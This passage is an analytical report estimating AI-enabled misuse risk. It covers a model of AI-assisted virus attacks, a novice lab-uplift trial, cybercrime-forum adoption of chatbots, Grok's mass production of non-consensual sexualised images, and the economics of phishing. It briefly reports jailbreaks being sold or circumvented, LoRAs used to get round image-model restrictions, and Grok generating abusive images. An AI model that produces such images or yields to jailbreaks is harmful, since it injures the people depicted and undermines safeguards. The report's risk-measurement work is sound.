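| Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance, AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, today | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The intervals for today and for the AI scenario overlap heavily, but most of the uncertainty, such as how deadly the epidemic would be, is common to both. The overlap therefore doesn't imply that AI might make no difference, and the sevenfold ratio is more informative than either absolute figure.

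The death figures are probably too low to use as averages. Righetti puts D at 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750 rather than 2,000. They differ because a few simulated draws combine high intent with a very severe epidemic, which raises the mean far more than the median. If the values are roughly log-normal, the interval from 146 to 35,000 implies a mean about four times the median. A government comparing this risk with others in deaths per year should use the mean.

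The six experts expected AI to have a smaller effect on ability than Righetti did. Their median for the number of people able to build a virus and get past the practical obstacles rose from 75,000 to 350,000 in the AI scenario, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The broad agreement on the final figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Even so, some of the experts' 90% ranges did not overlap.

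Righetti also models an AI system that helps people find a more dangerous virus. The number of able people stays at 981,000, but E rises to 30% and D to 10 million, so the median expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. A trial of laboratory skill would not detect any of that increase.

### Novices in a laboratory

When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study that measured how well non-experts do this kind of laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since published one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with Righetti as a senior author. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off.

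The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that represent the stages of building a virus. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

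Other measures were more favorable to the models. The model group had a higher completion rate than the control group at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, and estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence of modest help, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished, and the interval includes no effect.

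Estimating the number of people requires the difference in percentage points. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the same counts with a standard method (Newcombe's), runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Righetti's threshold of 10 points better lies outside that range, so these models probably did not reach it for volunteers like these. But his STEM group contains 20 million people, so each percentage point represents 200,000. The trial is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 1.4 million additional able people.

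### From the trial to the model

The trial is mainly useful for estimating L for STEM graduates, the group its volunteers most resemble. Half of the volunteers studied biological sciences and another third studied other STEM subjects. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti argues that one of the trial's main benefits was establishing how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

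The measured baseline of 6.6% can't simply replace the 1% assumed in the model. Doing so would raise the number of able STEM graduates today from 200,000 to 1.3 million, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.33%, but it would probably overstate the novices' ability. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. They also paid people by the hour, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, whereas most of the would-be attackers in Righetti's model give up within three months. The trial's short duration has the opposite effect, because some people who failed in eight weeks might have succeeded in a year.

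The estimate of uplift has similar problems. A determined attacker might get more out of the models than the trial's participants did. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, but it isn't clear that this held them back. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, neither the number of images nor the amount of use predicted success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

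The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants had access to the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the second half. According to METR, companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas this trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. An analyst who needs a value for L before a release will usually have to extrapolate from results for older models.

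The trial did not measure O, because the participants did not have to acquire materials or hide anything. It also did not measure intent or the spread and severity of a virus, and it left out the PhDs, who account for most of today's risk in Righetti's model. A trial of experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Computer-based studies are quicker, but using one as a substitute for L would make the estimated pool much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. The samples were small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 people with one did the programming tasks. Even a precise result would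 not measure L, because L requires producing a virus and these tasks test only work done at a computer.

### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was a 12% success rate without models and 27% with them. The superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who had the most relevant laboratory experience, overestimated novices the most, at 30% and 40%, though only 17 virologists took part. Much of the evidence for L also comes from expert judgement.

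Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This scenario is broader than Righetti's because it includes accidents and attacks by states. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

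The forecasters expected a fivefold gain in novices' success to roughly double the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's point values give nearly the same result. Multiplying only the STEM graduates' success rate by five raises his estimate of yearly risk by a factor of 1.8, because most of today's risk in his model comes from PhDs, whom the change does not affect. The forecasters may have had other reasons for expecting a smaller rise in risk than in success, such as doubts about novices' intent.

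Forecasts tied to benchmarks have been less stable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. If the forecasts had held, the median should then have been near 1.5%, but the respondents Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still said 0.3%. They were a different group, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people give a benchmark result less weight once a model has achieved it.

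The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast of the risk was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to build an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In Righetti's terms, safeguards on models would mostly lower L, and screening would mostly lower O.

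### Ability or intent

Biosecurity experts disagree about why nobody has carried out an attack like this. If hardly anyone wants to, making attacks easier may not lead to many more of them. If people have wanted to but couldn't, we can infer little from the past record about what will happen once they can.

The case for intent as the limit is that few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. Most want attention for a cause, and bombs are easier to make than biological weapons. A contagious disease also kills the attacker's own side, which may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax instead. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots. Righetti also notes that the COVID-19 pandemic does not appear to have made biological weapons more prominent in either group's thinking.

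The opposing argument is that difficulty itself explains much of this restraint. Some of Righetti's interviewees said that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American Unabomber, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been as accessible in their time as it is now. Someone acting alone has fewer allies to protect, and a few extremist ideologies favour indiscriminate killing. A person who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is also less likely to start than one who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. If so, ability and intent are not independent, and a model that raises people's ability to attack will also raise their intent.

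We cannot tell from the historical record which of these views is right, because the absence of an attack could mean that nobody wanted to carry one out or that nobody was able to. Righetti's comparisons for intent give very different estimates. Counting past plotters who might have switched to an epidemic weapon gives about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. The rate of known attempts to assassinate American presidents gives about 0.1 per million people. Surveyed experts and superforecasters gave values for STEM graduates from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03, with a 90% interval that extends tenfold in either direction, from 0.003 to 0.3.

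The next table shows the effect of such errors on the expected number of epidemics per 100 years, calculated from the point values.

| Change to the intent values | Today | AI scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 1.1 | 7 |
| All groups, one-tenth | 0.016 | 0.11 | 7 |
| All groups, ten times | 1.6 | 11 | 7 |
| PhDs only, ten times | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| STEM graduates only, ten times | 0.44 | 7.3 | 17 |

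If Righetti is wrong about everyone's intent by the same factor, AI still multiplies the risk by seven, but it adds a different number of deaths. On the published medians, a tenfold error would change that number from 12,000 a year to 1,200 or 120,000. An error about one group also changes the multiplier. If trained biologists are much more willing to attack than he assumes, most of the risk exists without AI, and AI adds relatively little. If STEM graduates are more willing, AI multiplies the risk by far more, because it gives the ability to attack to people who already have the motive.

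Because the factors multiply, doubling either ability or intent across all groups doubles the risk, so neither is strictly the limit. But the model implies that would-be attackers already exist. Multiplying R by the size of each group gives a total of about 2.6 people a year worldwide who would spend at least a month trying. Only about one in 330 of them could succeed in the laboratory and get past the other obstacles. If all of them could do the laboratory work, and nothing else changed, there would be an epidemic about every seven years. On these numbers, low intent would not be enough protection by itself, so someone who thinks intent is the limit has to argue that 2.6 is far too high.

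In Righetti's simulations, raising only the laboratory success of STEM graduates to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their intent to one per million keeps them below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. The most important disagreement is therefore about how strongly intent responds to ability. Righetti assumes that intent doubles in the two less trained groups, and no trial of laboratory skill can test that assumption.

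Governments may be able to narrow the range for intent, since they know of plots that never became public. For ricin, a poison that people can make without a laboratory of this kind, the public record shows about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some of the experts Righetti consulted believed that more than ten people a year have the intent. His estimate for viruses already makes some allowance for missing cases. If that allowance missed an undercount as large as the one these experts suspect for ricin, about one in a million STEM graduates would have the intent. At that rate, even today's ability implies tens of thousands of expected deaths a year.

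## How tools for misuse are adopted

Someone who is able and willing to attack may still never use an AI model to do it, because they may not know that it works, may not trust it, or may already have an easier method. Righetti's AI scenario skips this step by raising a whole group's success rate at once. In practice, people adopt a tool over months or years, so an estimate of misuse in a given year depends on how many have adopted it by then. That number can stay small for a long time or jump within days. Cybercriminals have discussed chatbots since 2022 and still do most things as they did before, but users of the social network X made millions of sexualised images with its chatbot, Grok, in under two weeks.

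### The Bass model

The usual formula for the spread of a new product comes from marketing research. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass tested it on eleven durable goods and found that it predicted the sales peak and its timing well. Some people adopt a product independently, and others copy earlier buyers:

new adopters per year = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- M is the number of people who will eventually adopt.
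- N is the number who have adopted so far, which leaves M − N who have not.
- p, the coefficient of innovation, is the yearly chance that a person adopts without any influence from earlier adopters, for example after reading a news report.
- q, the coefficient of imitation, is the strength of earlier adopters' influence. They add q × N/M to each remaining person's yearly chance.

N and p are the customary symbols here, and differ from the number of actors and the chance of success in the four-factor formula.

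Suppose 10,000 people would eventually use a certain fraud tool, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year. In the first year they have nobody to imitate, so 1% of them, or 100 people, adopt it. In the second year, those 100 raise everyone else's chance of adopting from 1% to 1.4%, so about 139 of the remaining 9,900 adopt it.

A tool that works without skilled adaptation has a higher p, because people who hear about it can use it immediately. The table compares the first tool with one that differs only in having a p of 0.1.

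| Year | New adopters, p = 0.01 | Total | New adopters, p = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 139 | 239 | 1,260 | 2,260 |
| 3 | 191 | 429 | 1,474 | 3,734 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,039 | 1,467 | 6,763 |
| 10 | 998 | 4,721 | 166 | 9,825 |

The same 10,000 people eventually adopt both tools, but after three years the easier one has almost nine times as many users. The harder one has reached only 4% of its eventual users, so an observer might well conclude that criminals aren't interested in it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that their flat phishing figures could be misread in the same way.

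M is also hard to estimate from early figures. A tool with 5,000 eventual users, p = 0.02 and q = 0.414 would also gain 100 adopters in the first year and 139 in the second. After five years it would have 1,011 users, compared with 1,039 for the tool with twice as many eventual users. No realistic count of criminals is accurate enough to distinguish the two, so researchers have to estimate M from other evidence, such as the number of people already committing that kind of crime.

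The formula also assumes that nobody who adopts a tool ever stops using it. *The Bass Model*, a technical note on the formula, describes M as people "all of whom will eventually adopt the product". In practice, some criminals give up, and the police arrest others. Suppose half of the first tool's users quit each year and rejoin the pool of possible adopters. Each user brings in at most 0.4 new users a year, so imitation alone can't replace the losses, and the number of active users levels off at about 720 instead of approaching 10,000.

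The formula also leaves out safeguards and substitutes. A developer that blocks a popular trick lowers p and q partway through adoption, and if there is a good free alternative, most of the 10,000 may never need the tool. The formula counts only first uses, so it doesn't measure how often each person uses the tool afterward.

### From preconditions to saturation

An alternative is to ask what would stop a particular crime from growing. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den* (2021), treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divide the growth of a new crime into six stages. The examples below concern spam websites that earn money from advertising. They draw on forum discussions and analysis in Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*

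1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Advertisers pay for visitors, and search engines send visitors to websites.
2. Barriers to entry keep people out. They are low for spam sites because ready-made templates circulate on forums.
3. Pathways to scale let a small operation grow. A chatbot can turn a list of local doctors into hundreds of pages of text.
4. Bottlenecks hold that growth back. Operators still spend a lot of time editing, so that search engines don't rank the pages as junk.
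5. Defenders are absent or ineffective. Filters look for repeated patterns, and machine-written text repeats itself less than a template does.
6. Saturation sets a limit. Operators have complained since 2024 of falling revenue, as more people ask chatbots instead of searching, and they respond by producing even more pages.

Removing an obstacle matters only if that obstacle was holding the crime back. A capability evaluation may show that a model writes good code, which lowers a barrier at the second stage, but a fraudster who buys ready-made code gains little. The six stages are more useful for choosing values in a formula like Bass's than for producing a number themselves, since a crime with a hard bottleneck needs a smaller M, however capable the AI model is.

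Lack of outside funding also slows adoption. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the team that developed the framework points out that a malware gang can't raise venture capital and has to pay for new products out of its profits. Few criminals can lose money for years while they work out how to use AI, as a legitimate start-up can.

### What happened on the forums

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of adoption in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from open cybercrime forums. They kept every thread that contained a term such as "LLM", "Claude" or "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from a plain-language description). This left 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

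Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 spread across topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model had put 97.3% of the threads in its "other" category, and the ones it selected were longer and more detailed than most. Hughes and colleagues say that the selected threads alone would have been badly misleading, because they made a rare activity look typical. Anyone who generalises from examples of misuse selected by a model risks the same mistake.

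Criminals adopted AI mainly where they already relied on automation and earned little from each attempt. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run social media bots, produce e-books and talk to the targets of romance scams, often earning no more than a few hundred dollars a week. They also used it to make bots look more human, so that platforms would not ban them. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model, and almost no discussion of using AI to run ransomware, botnets or attacks that knock websites offline.

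Novices gained little from chatbots, partly because they could already get working scripts free or cheaply on these forums. Someone who can't program also can't tell which part of a chatbot's code is broken. Experienced members had more success, though mostly with generic programming and often for legitimate jobs.

Forum discussions show little successful use of products advertised as criminal chatbots. Most threads about them consisted of speculation and requests for free access, and the developers of one admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations and, according to Hughes and colleagues, also found very little successful use. Help Net Security's account of that study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, reports that WormGPT made up 26% of product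 mentions, but that many of the products resold a mainstream model with a jailbreak. Counting mentions or advertisements would therefore greatly overstate the number of separate tools, and probably the number of users.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that people learn cybercrime from each other. Newcomers want company and a reputation as well as knowledge, and forum members complained when others posted chatbot text. Learning alone from a chatbot is therefore less attractive than it sounds. Social learning also affects q in the Bass model, because people copy what their community respects. Members of the more technical forums still argue about whether using AI counts as cheating.

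The forum evidence on safeguards is encouraging. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. A determined person can keep looking for new ones, but it is hard to build a business on jailbreaks that fail so quickly. Safeguards do much less against skilled members who ask for ordinary code, because those requests look innocent and need no jailbreak.

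Hughes and colleagues suggest using black-market prices to measure how well safeguards work. In 2023, one forum member was selling AI-made nude images of any woman for $1 each, or 90 for $75. If safeguards improve, the price of such a service should rise. But competition or weak demand could lower the price, so researchers would need to consider it alongside the number of sellers.

### The agents of 2026

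The main sample ends before AI agents became common, but Hughes and colleagues added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, they saw members adopt Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Members used agents mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots. There was also notably more discussion of "phone farms", racks of mobile phones that make bots look like separate people. Many members announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

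The July data changed the study's conclusion somewhat. The peer-reviewed version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which predates those data, suggested that even complaining about the rise of the "vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption. The revised version describes an intensification of existing criminal services, but still not a break with them. The data do not cover models released after 10 July, and six months is a short time in which to see a new criminal business grow.

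The argument also relies heavily on a lack of discussion. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI had made hacking much more profitable, people would be selling tools and guides on the forums. This is plausible, because people do so with other innovations. But discussion of spam articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that members stopped talking because the methods worked. If so, a lack of discussion is weak evidence that a method has failed, and someone with a profitable method also has good reason not to advertise it. The count of threads is also incomplete. In a check on boards devoted to AI, the software that sorted threads by topic failed to place 43.7% of them.

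The best contrary evidence comes from outside the forums, and Hughes and colleagues cite much of it themselves. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a cyber-espionage group had used its coding assistant to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale, although critics pointed to a high failure rate. Luu and Samuel found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before. Police and security staff interviewed for a 2025 report by the research centre CeTAS described criminals using AI in fraud and impersonation.

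The espionage case is the strongest of these because it concerns an actual operation, but it involves one unusually capable group. The before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The forums are open to anyone, and Hughes and colleagues accept that professional fraudsters probably work elsewhere. Their study is good evidence that AI had not brought in large numbers of capable newcomers by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about total harm, because a few professional groups may cause most of it.

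The risk from AI also depends on adoption by victims, because criminals can benefit from AI systems that they never adopt themselves. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* warns that the more immediate danger comes from companies and members of the public installing poorly secured AI systems, which attackers could exploit with little skill.

### Grok and the mass platform

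The use of Grok to make sexualised images surged seven months after the news site 404 Media reported, in May 2025, that it would undress women in public on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026, a study of the technologies behind such images). People had already been selling such images for years. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted 311,762 images from Grok's public account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, a fourteenfold increase.

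New users faced almost no barriers, since anyone with an account could reply to a photograph with a short request, and Grok posted the result where other people could see it and try the same thing. In the Bass model, Musk's post raised p by reaching a huge audience at once, and each public image raised q by advertising the tool. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts in which, according to The Guardian, users also coached one another on prompts. We can't attribute the whole increase to publicity, because Hughes and colleagues refer to updates to Grok in early 2026, and better software or looser restrictions may also have contributed.

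Two estimates of the volume explain their methods well enough to assess.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Who is depicted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

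The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center, a British non-profit, found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled this up to all 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. The sample is large enough that random error is only about 30,000 images either way. The Center's definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more, because it includes anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Times figure is safer to use as a minimum.

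Neither estimate distinguishes images made with consent from those made without it. In the Dublin sample, nearly three-quarters of the posts were requests to add or remove clothing in images of real women or minors without their consent. The sample is small and consists of requests rather than finished images, so multiplying either total by that share would only roughly estimate the number of abusive images.

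The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample doesn't support treating 23,000 as a minimum, and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse images, since the Center's category was broader.

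All these figures count images rather than people. The Times total would come from 360,000 people if the average user made five sexualised images, but from only 36,000 if the average were 50. The number of victims is also unclear, because users could make many images of the same woman. Both estimates also exclude images that people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

X slowed the surge by restricting access. On 8 January, it limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later, it said it would stop the account from showing real people in revealing clothing, but the app and website still made such images, according to Conger and colleagues. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Grok's developer had introduced further limits for British users of the standalone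 chatbot by October 2026. At that point, the regulator, Ofcom, was still deciding whether X had complied with the law.

The forum study and the Grok case are compatible. On the forums, AI competed with scripts that already worked, and safeguards made it unreliable. Grok was free and required no skill, and it replaced a service that cost money and took some effort to find. Grok's users were also different, and many would probably never have joined a cybercrime forum.

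### Open-weight models

Developers cannot control access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. X could reduce the flow of images in days because every request went through its servers. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model needs no account, pays only the cost of running a computer, and can keep using the model after the developer changes its policy.

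However, open models did not dominate on the forums. In the posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, members described the models they could run themselves as slower, much less useful and demanding of hardware. Many still preferred the mainstream chatbots, despite the refusals and bans. For text and code, open models therefore still lagged far enough behind closed ones in practice to make safeguards on the closed models worthwhile.

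This protection lasts only as long as the lag does. Suppose safeguards hold p at 0.01 for the first tool in the earlier example, and after two years someone releases an open model that does the same job so easily that p rises to 0.1. The third year would then bring 1,069 new adopters instead of 191. We can't predict when this will happen from a general benchmark, because what matters is the lag on the specific task criminals want done. An open model that trails by a year in programming may already be good enough to write scam messages.

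Open models are already good enough to make sexualised images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the website 4chan where people request fake sexual images of real women and men. It names the Stable Diffusion image models and the Wan video models as technologies that have made the threat worse. Users can adapt such models on an ordinary computer through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on, also called a LoRA, instead of the whole model. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that people who make child abuse images use LoRAs to get round restrictions.

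Downloads of these add-ons are one of the few things outsiders can count, but they are a poor measure of the number of users. One person may download 50 add-ons and use two, and automated programs download files as well. A single download can also serve many people, because people on the 4chan board who have the tools fulfil requests from those who don't. If 1,000 downloads lead to 100 active makers and each fulfils 50 requests, the result is 5,000 images, some of them for people who never used the software. To estimate misuse from download counts, a researcher would need to survey or observe what people do after downloading.

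The count is more useful for following one type of add-on over time, particularly when a website changes its rules. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* lists another 404 Media report from May 2025, about Civitai's ban on content depicting real people. Civitai is a large website for sharing image models and add-ons, and 404 Media's headline described the ban as a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual pornography. A fall in downloads after such a ban would show that the website had lost traffic, but people who already had the files could keep using them and pass them on.

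## When the payoff from misuse depends on how many others do it

The estimates so far mostly assume that an attacker's prospects don't depend on how many other attackers there are. In practice, someone else may have already emptied the victim's account or written the software a fraudster needs. Game theorists call a payoff frequency-dependent if it rises or falls with the share of the population using the same strategy. With such payoffs, one user's gain in a test can be a poor predictor of what happens once thousands of people have the same tool.

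### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of a population that misuses a tool. Misusers earn an average payoff M and everyone else earns O, and both may depend on x. The average payoff across the whole population is xM + (1 − x)O. The replicator equation assumes that a strategy grows in proportion to the difference between its own payoff and this average:

dx/dt = x[M − xM − (1 − x)O] = x(1 − x)(M − O)

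If D(x) stands for M − O, the extra payoff from misuse, this becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)D(x)

The same equation follows from payoff-biased imitation. Suppose people meet at random, compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earns more. Meetings between a misuser and a non-misuser occur in proportion to x(1 − x), and the net number of people who switch at such meetings is proportional to D. If nobody misuses the tool, there is no misuser to copy and the share stays at zero. Unlike in the Bass model, people abandon misuse when it pays less than the alternative.

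The share rises where D is positive, falls where D is negative and stops changing where D is zero. The table gives D for the worked examples of crowding and mutual support below.

| Share misusing the tool | Crowding, g = 0.2 | Crowding, g = 0.4 | Mutual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.12 | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| 25% | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 75% | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.40 |

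### Crowding

Suppose each additional misuser makes misuse less profitable for the others:

D(x) = g − dx

Here g is the extra payoff from misuse when hardly anyone misuses the tool, and d is how fast that payoff falls as the share of misusers, x, rises. The extra payoff reaches zero at x = g/d. Misuse spreads below that share and declines above it, so if g is smaller than d, the population settles at g/d. If g is larger, the extra payoff stays positive even when everyone misuses the tool, and the share goes to 100%.

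With d = 0.8 and g = 0.2, the share settles at 25%. A better AI model that raises g to 0.4 moves the share to 50%. In a population of 10,000, this means another 2,500 people join the 2,500 existing misusers, and competition removes the extra payoff for everyone. If each misuser does the same damage as before, the harm doubles. An analyst who multiplied the extra gain of 0.2 by the 2,500 existing misusers would wrongly predict that they earn 500 more between them, and would miss the 2,500 new misusers.

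Crowding can also make people worse off when nobody means any harm. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. People work in pairs and share the benefits, and each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. For one set of values in the paper, the extra payoff from using AI instead of working is 0.5 − x, where x is the share of people using AI, so half the population ends up using it. The average payoff falls from 2.5 without AI to 2.25 with it, because each user's partner bears as much of the lost quality as the user does.

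### Phishing as a commons

The best-known account of crowding in cybercrime is *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008), which compares phishing to fishing in open waters, where any boat may enter and each catch leaves less for the others. The money that phishers can steal is limited and takes time to replenish, partly because victims become more careful. If phishing pays better than the other work available to them, more people take it up, until the average return falls to what they could earn elsewhere. Total takings then equal the total cost of the phishers' time and equipment.

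Suppose phishers steal an average of $40 − $2 × E per hour, where E is the total hours they work in a year, in millions. If an hour costs a phisher $10, mostly in lost earnings from other work, people keep joining until E reaches 15, and the total stolen is $150 million a year. The table shows the results for other hourly costs.

| Cost of an hour's phishing | Hours per year | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
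| $30 | 5 million | $150 million |
| $20 | 10 million | $200 million |
| $10 | 15 million | $150 million |
| $5 | 17.5 million | $87.5 million |
| $5, twice as many potential victims | 35 million | $175 million |

Cheaper phishing always brings more phishing, but beyond 10 million hours it reduces total theft, because phishers deplete the pool faster than it recovers. Herley and Florêncio argue that real phishing is past this peak, so growing numbers of phishing emails indicate poor returns. Operators of spam websites similarly responded to falling revenue by producing more pages. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley likewise concluded that automation makes phishing easier to enter and lowers the return to each attacker.

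The evidence that phishing is past the peak is weak. Herley and Florêncio cite an estimate that 66% of people had received phishing emails, but someone who has received such an email may still fall for a better one. If phishing is not past the peak, cheaper tools increase total theft, as when the cost falls from $30 to $20. An AI model might also increase the number of potential victims, for example by writing convincing messages in languages that few phishers speak. In the last row, it doubles that number and cuts the cost of phishing from $10 to $5, and total theft rises from $150 million to $175 million.

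Herley and Florêncio put American phishing losses at about $61 million a year. They estimated that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, assumed that half of those lost money, and multiplied by the median loss in a survey, $200. Divided among the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in an online market for stolen data, the total is about $540 each, but those participants were not necessarily phishers. The total is also open to question, because calculating it requires the mean loss, which was $886 in the same survey and would give about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio rejected the mean because a few exaggerated answers could have inflated it, but a few real victims with very large losses would have the same effect.

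In a reply on the funsec mailing list, Moriarty (2009) pointed out that people in many developing countries can live well on less than the American minimum wage. This is a fair objection to the word "profitless", but it fits the model, in which people with poorly paid alternatives drive out those with better ones. It also means low earnings per phisher are no reason to expect phishing to stop.

Phishers also differ in skill. Herley and Florêncio acknowledge this but reply that entry still drives the average return down to the average cost. When costs are unequal, however, only the last people to join have to break even. A skilled group with low costs can keep making a profit while thousands of newcomers earn next to nothing. If such groups cause most of the harm, average earnings are a poor measure of it.

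The model also assumes that people leave when phishing stops paying. Herley and Florêncio expect some to stay too long, because they are gambling on a big win or believe exaggerated reports of easy money. New recruits can also replace those who quit, so phishing can continue even if most phishers end up worse off.

Lower profits for attackers don't necessarily mean less harm to victims, because much of the harm doesn't depend on what attackers earn. Herley and Florêncio consider the loss of trust in email and online commerce more serious than the stolen money. In the example, cutting the cost from $10 to $5 reduces theft by $62.5 million but adds 2.5 million hours of phishing. If each of those hours costs other people more than $25 in filtering, repairs and lost trust, the total harm rises. A sexualised image of a real person can hurt that person just as much if its maker earns nothing from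 it.

### Mutual support

Misuse can also become more rewarding as it spreads:

D(x) = −c + rx

A lone misuser's payoff is c lower than other people's, and r measures how much the payoff from misuse rises with the share of misusers, x. Misuse and proper use have equal payoffs at x = c/r, which is a tipping point. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.8, misuse dies out if its share starts below 25% and spreads to the whole population if it starts above 25%.

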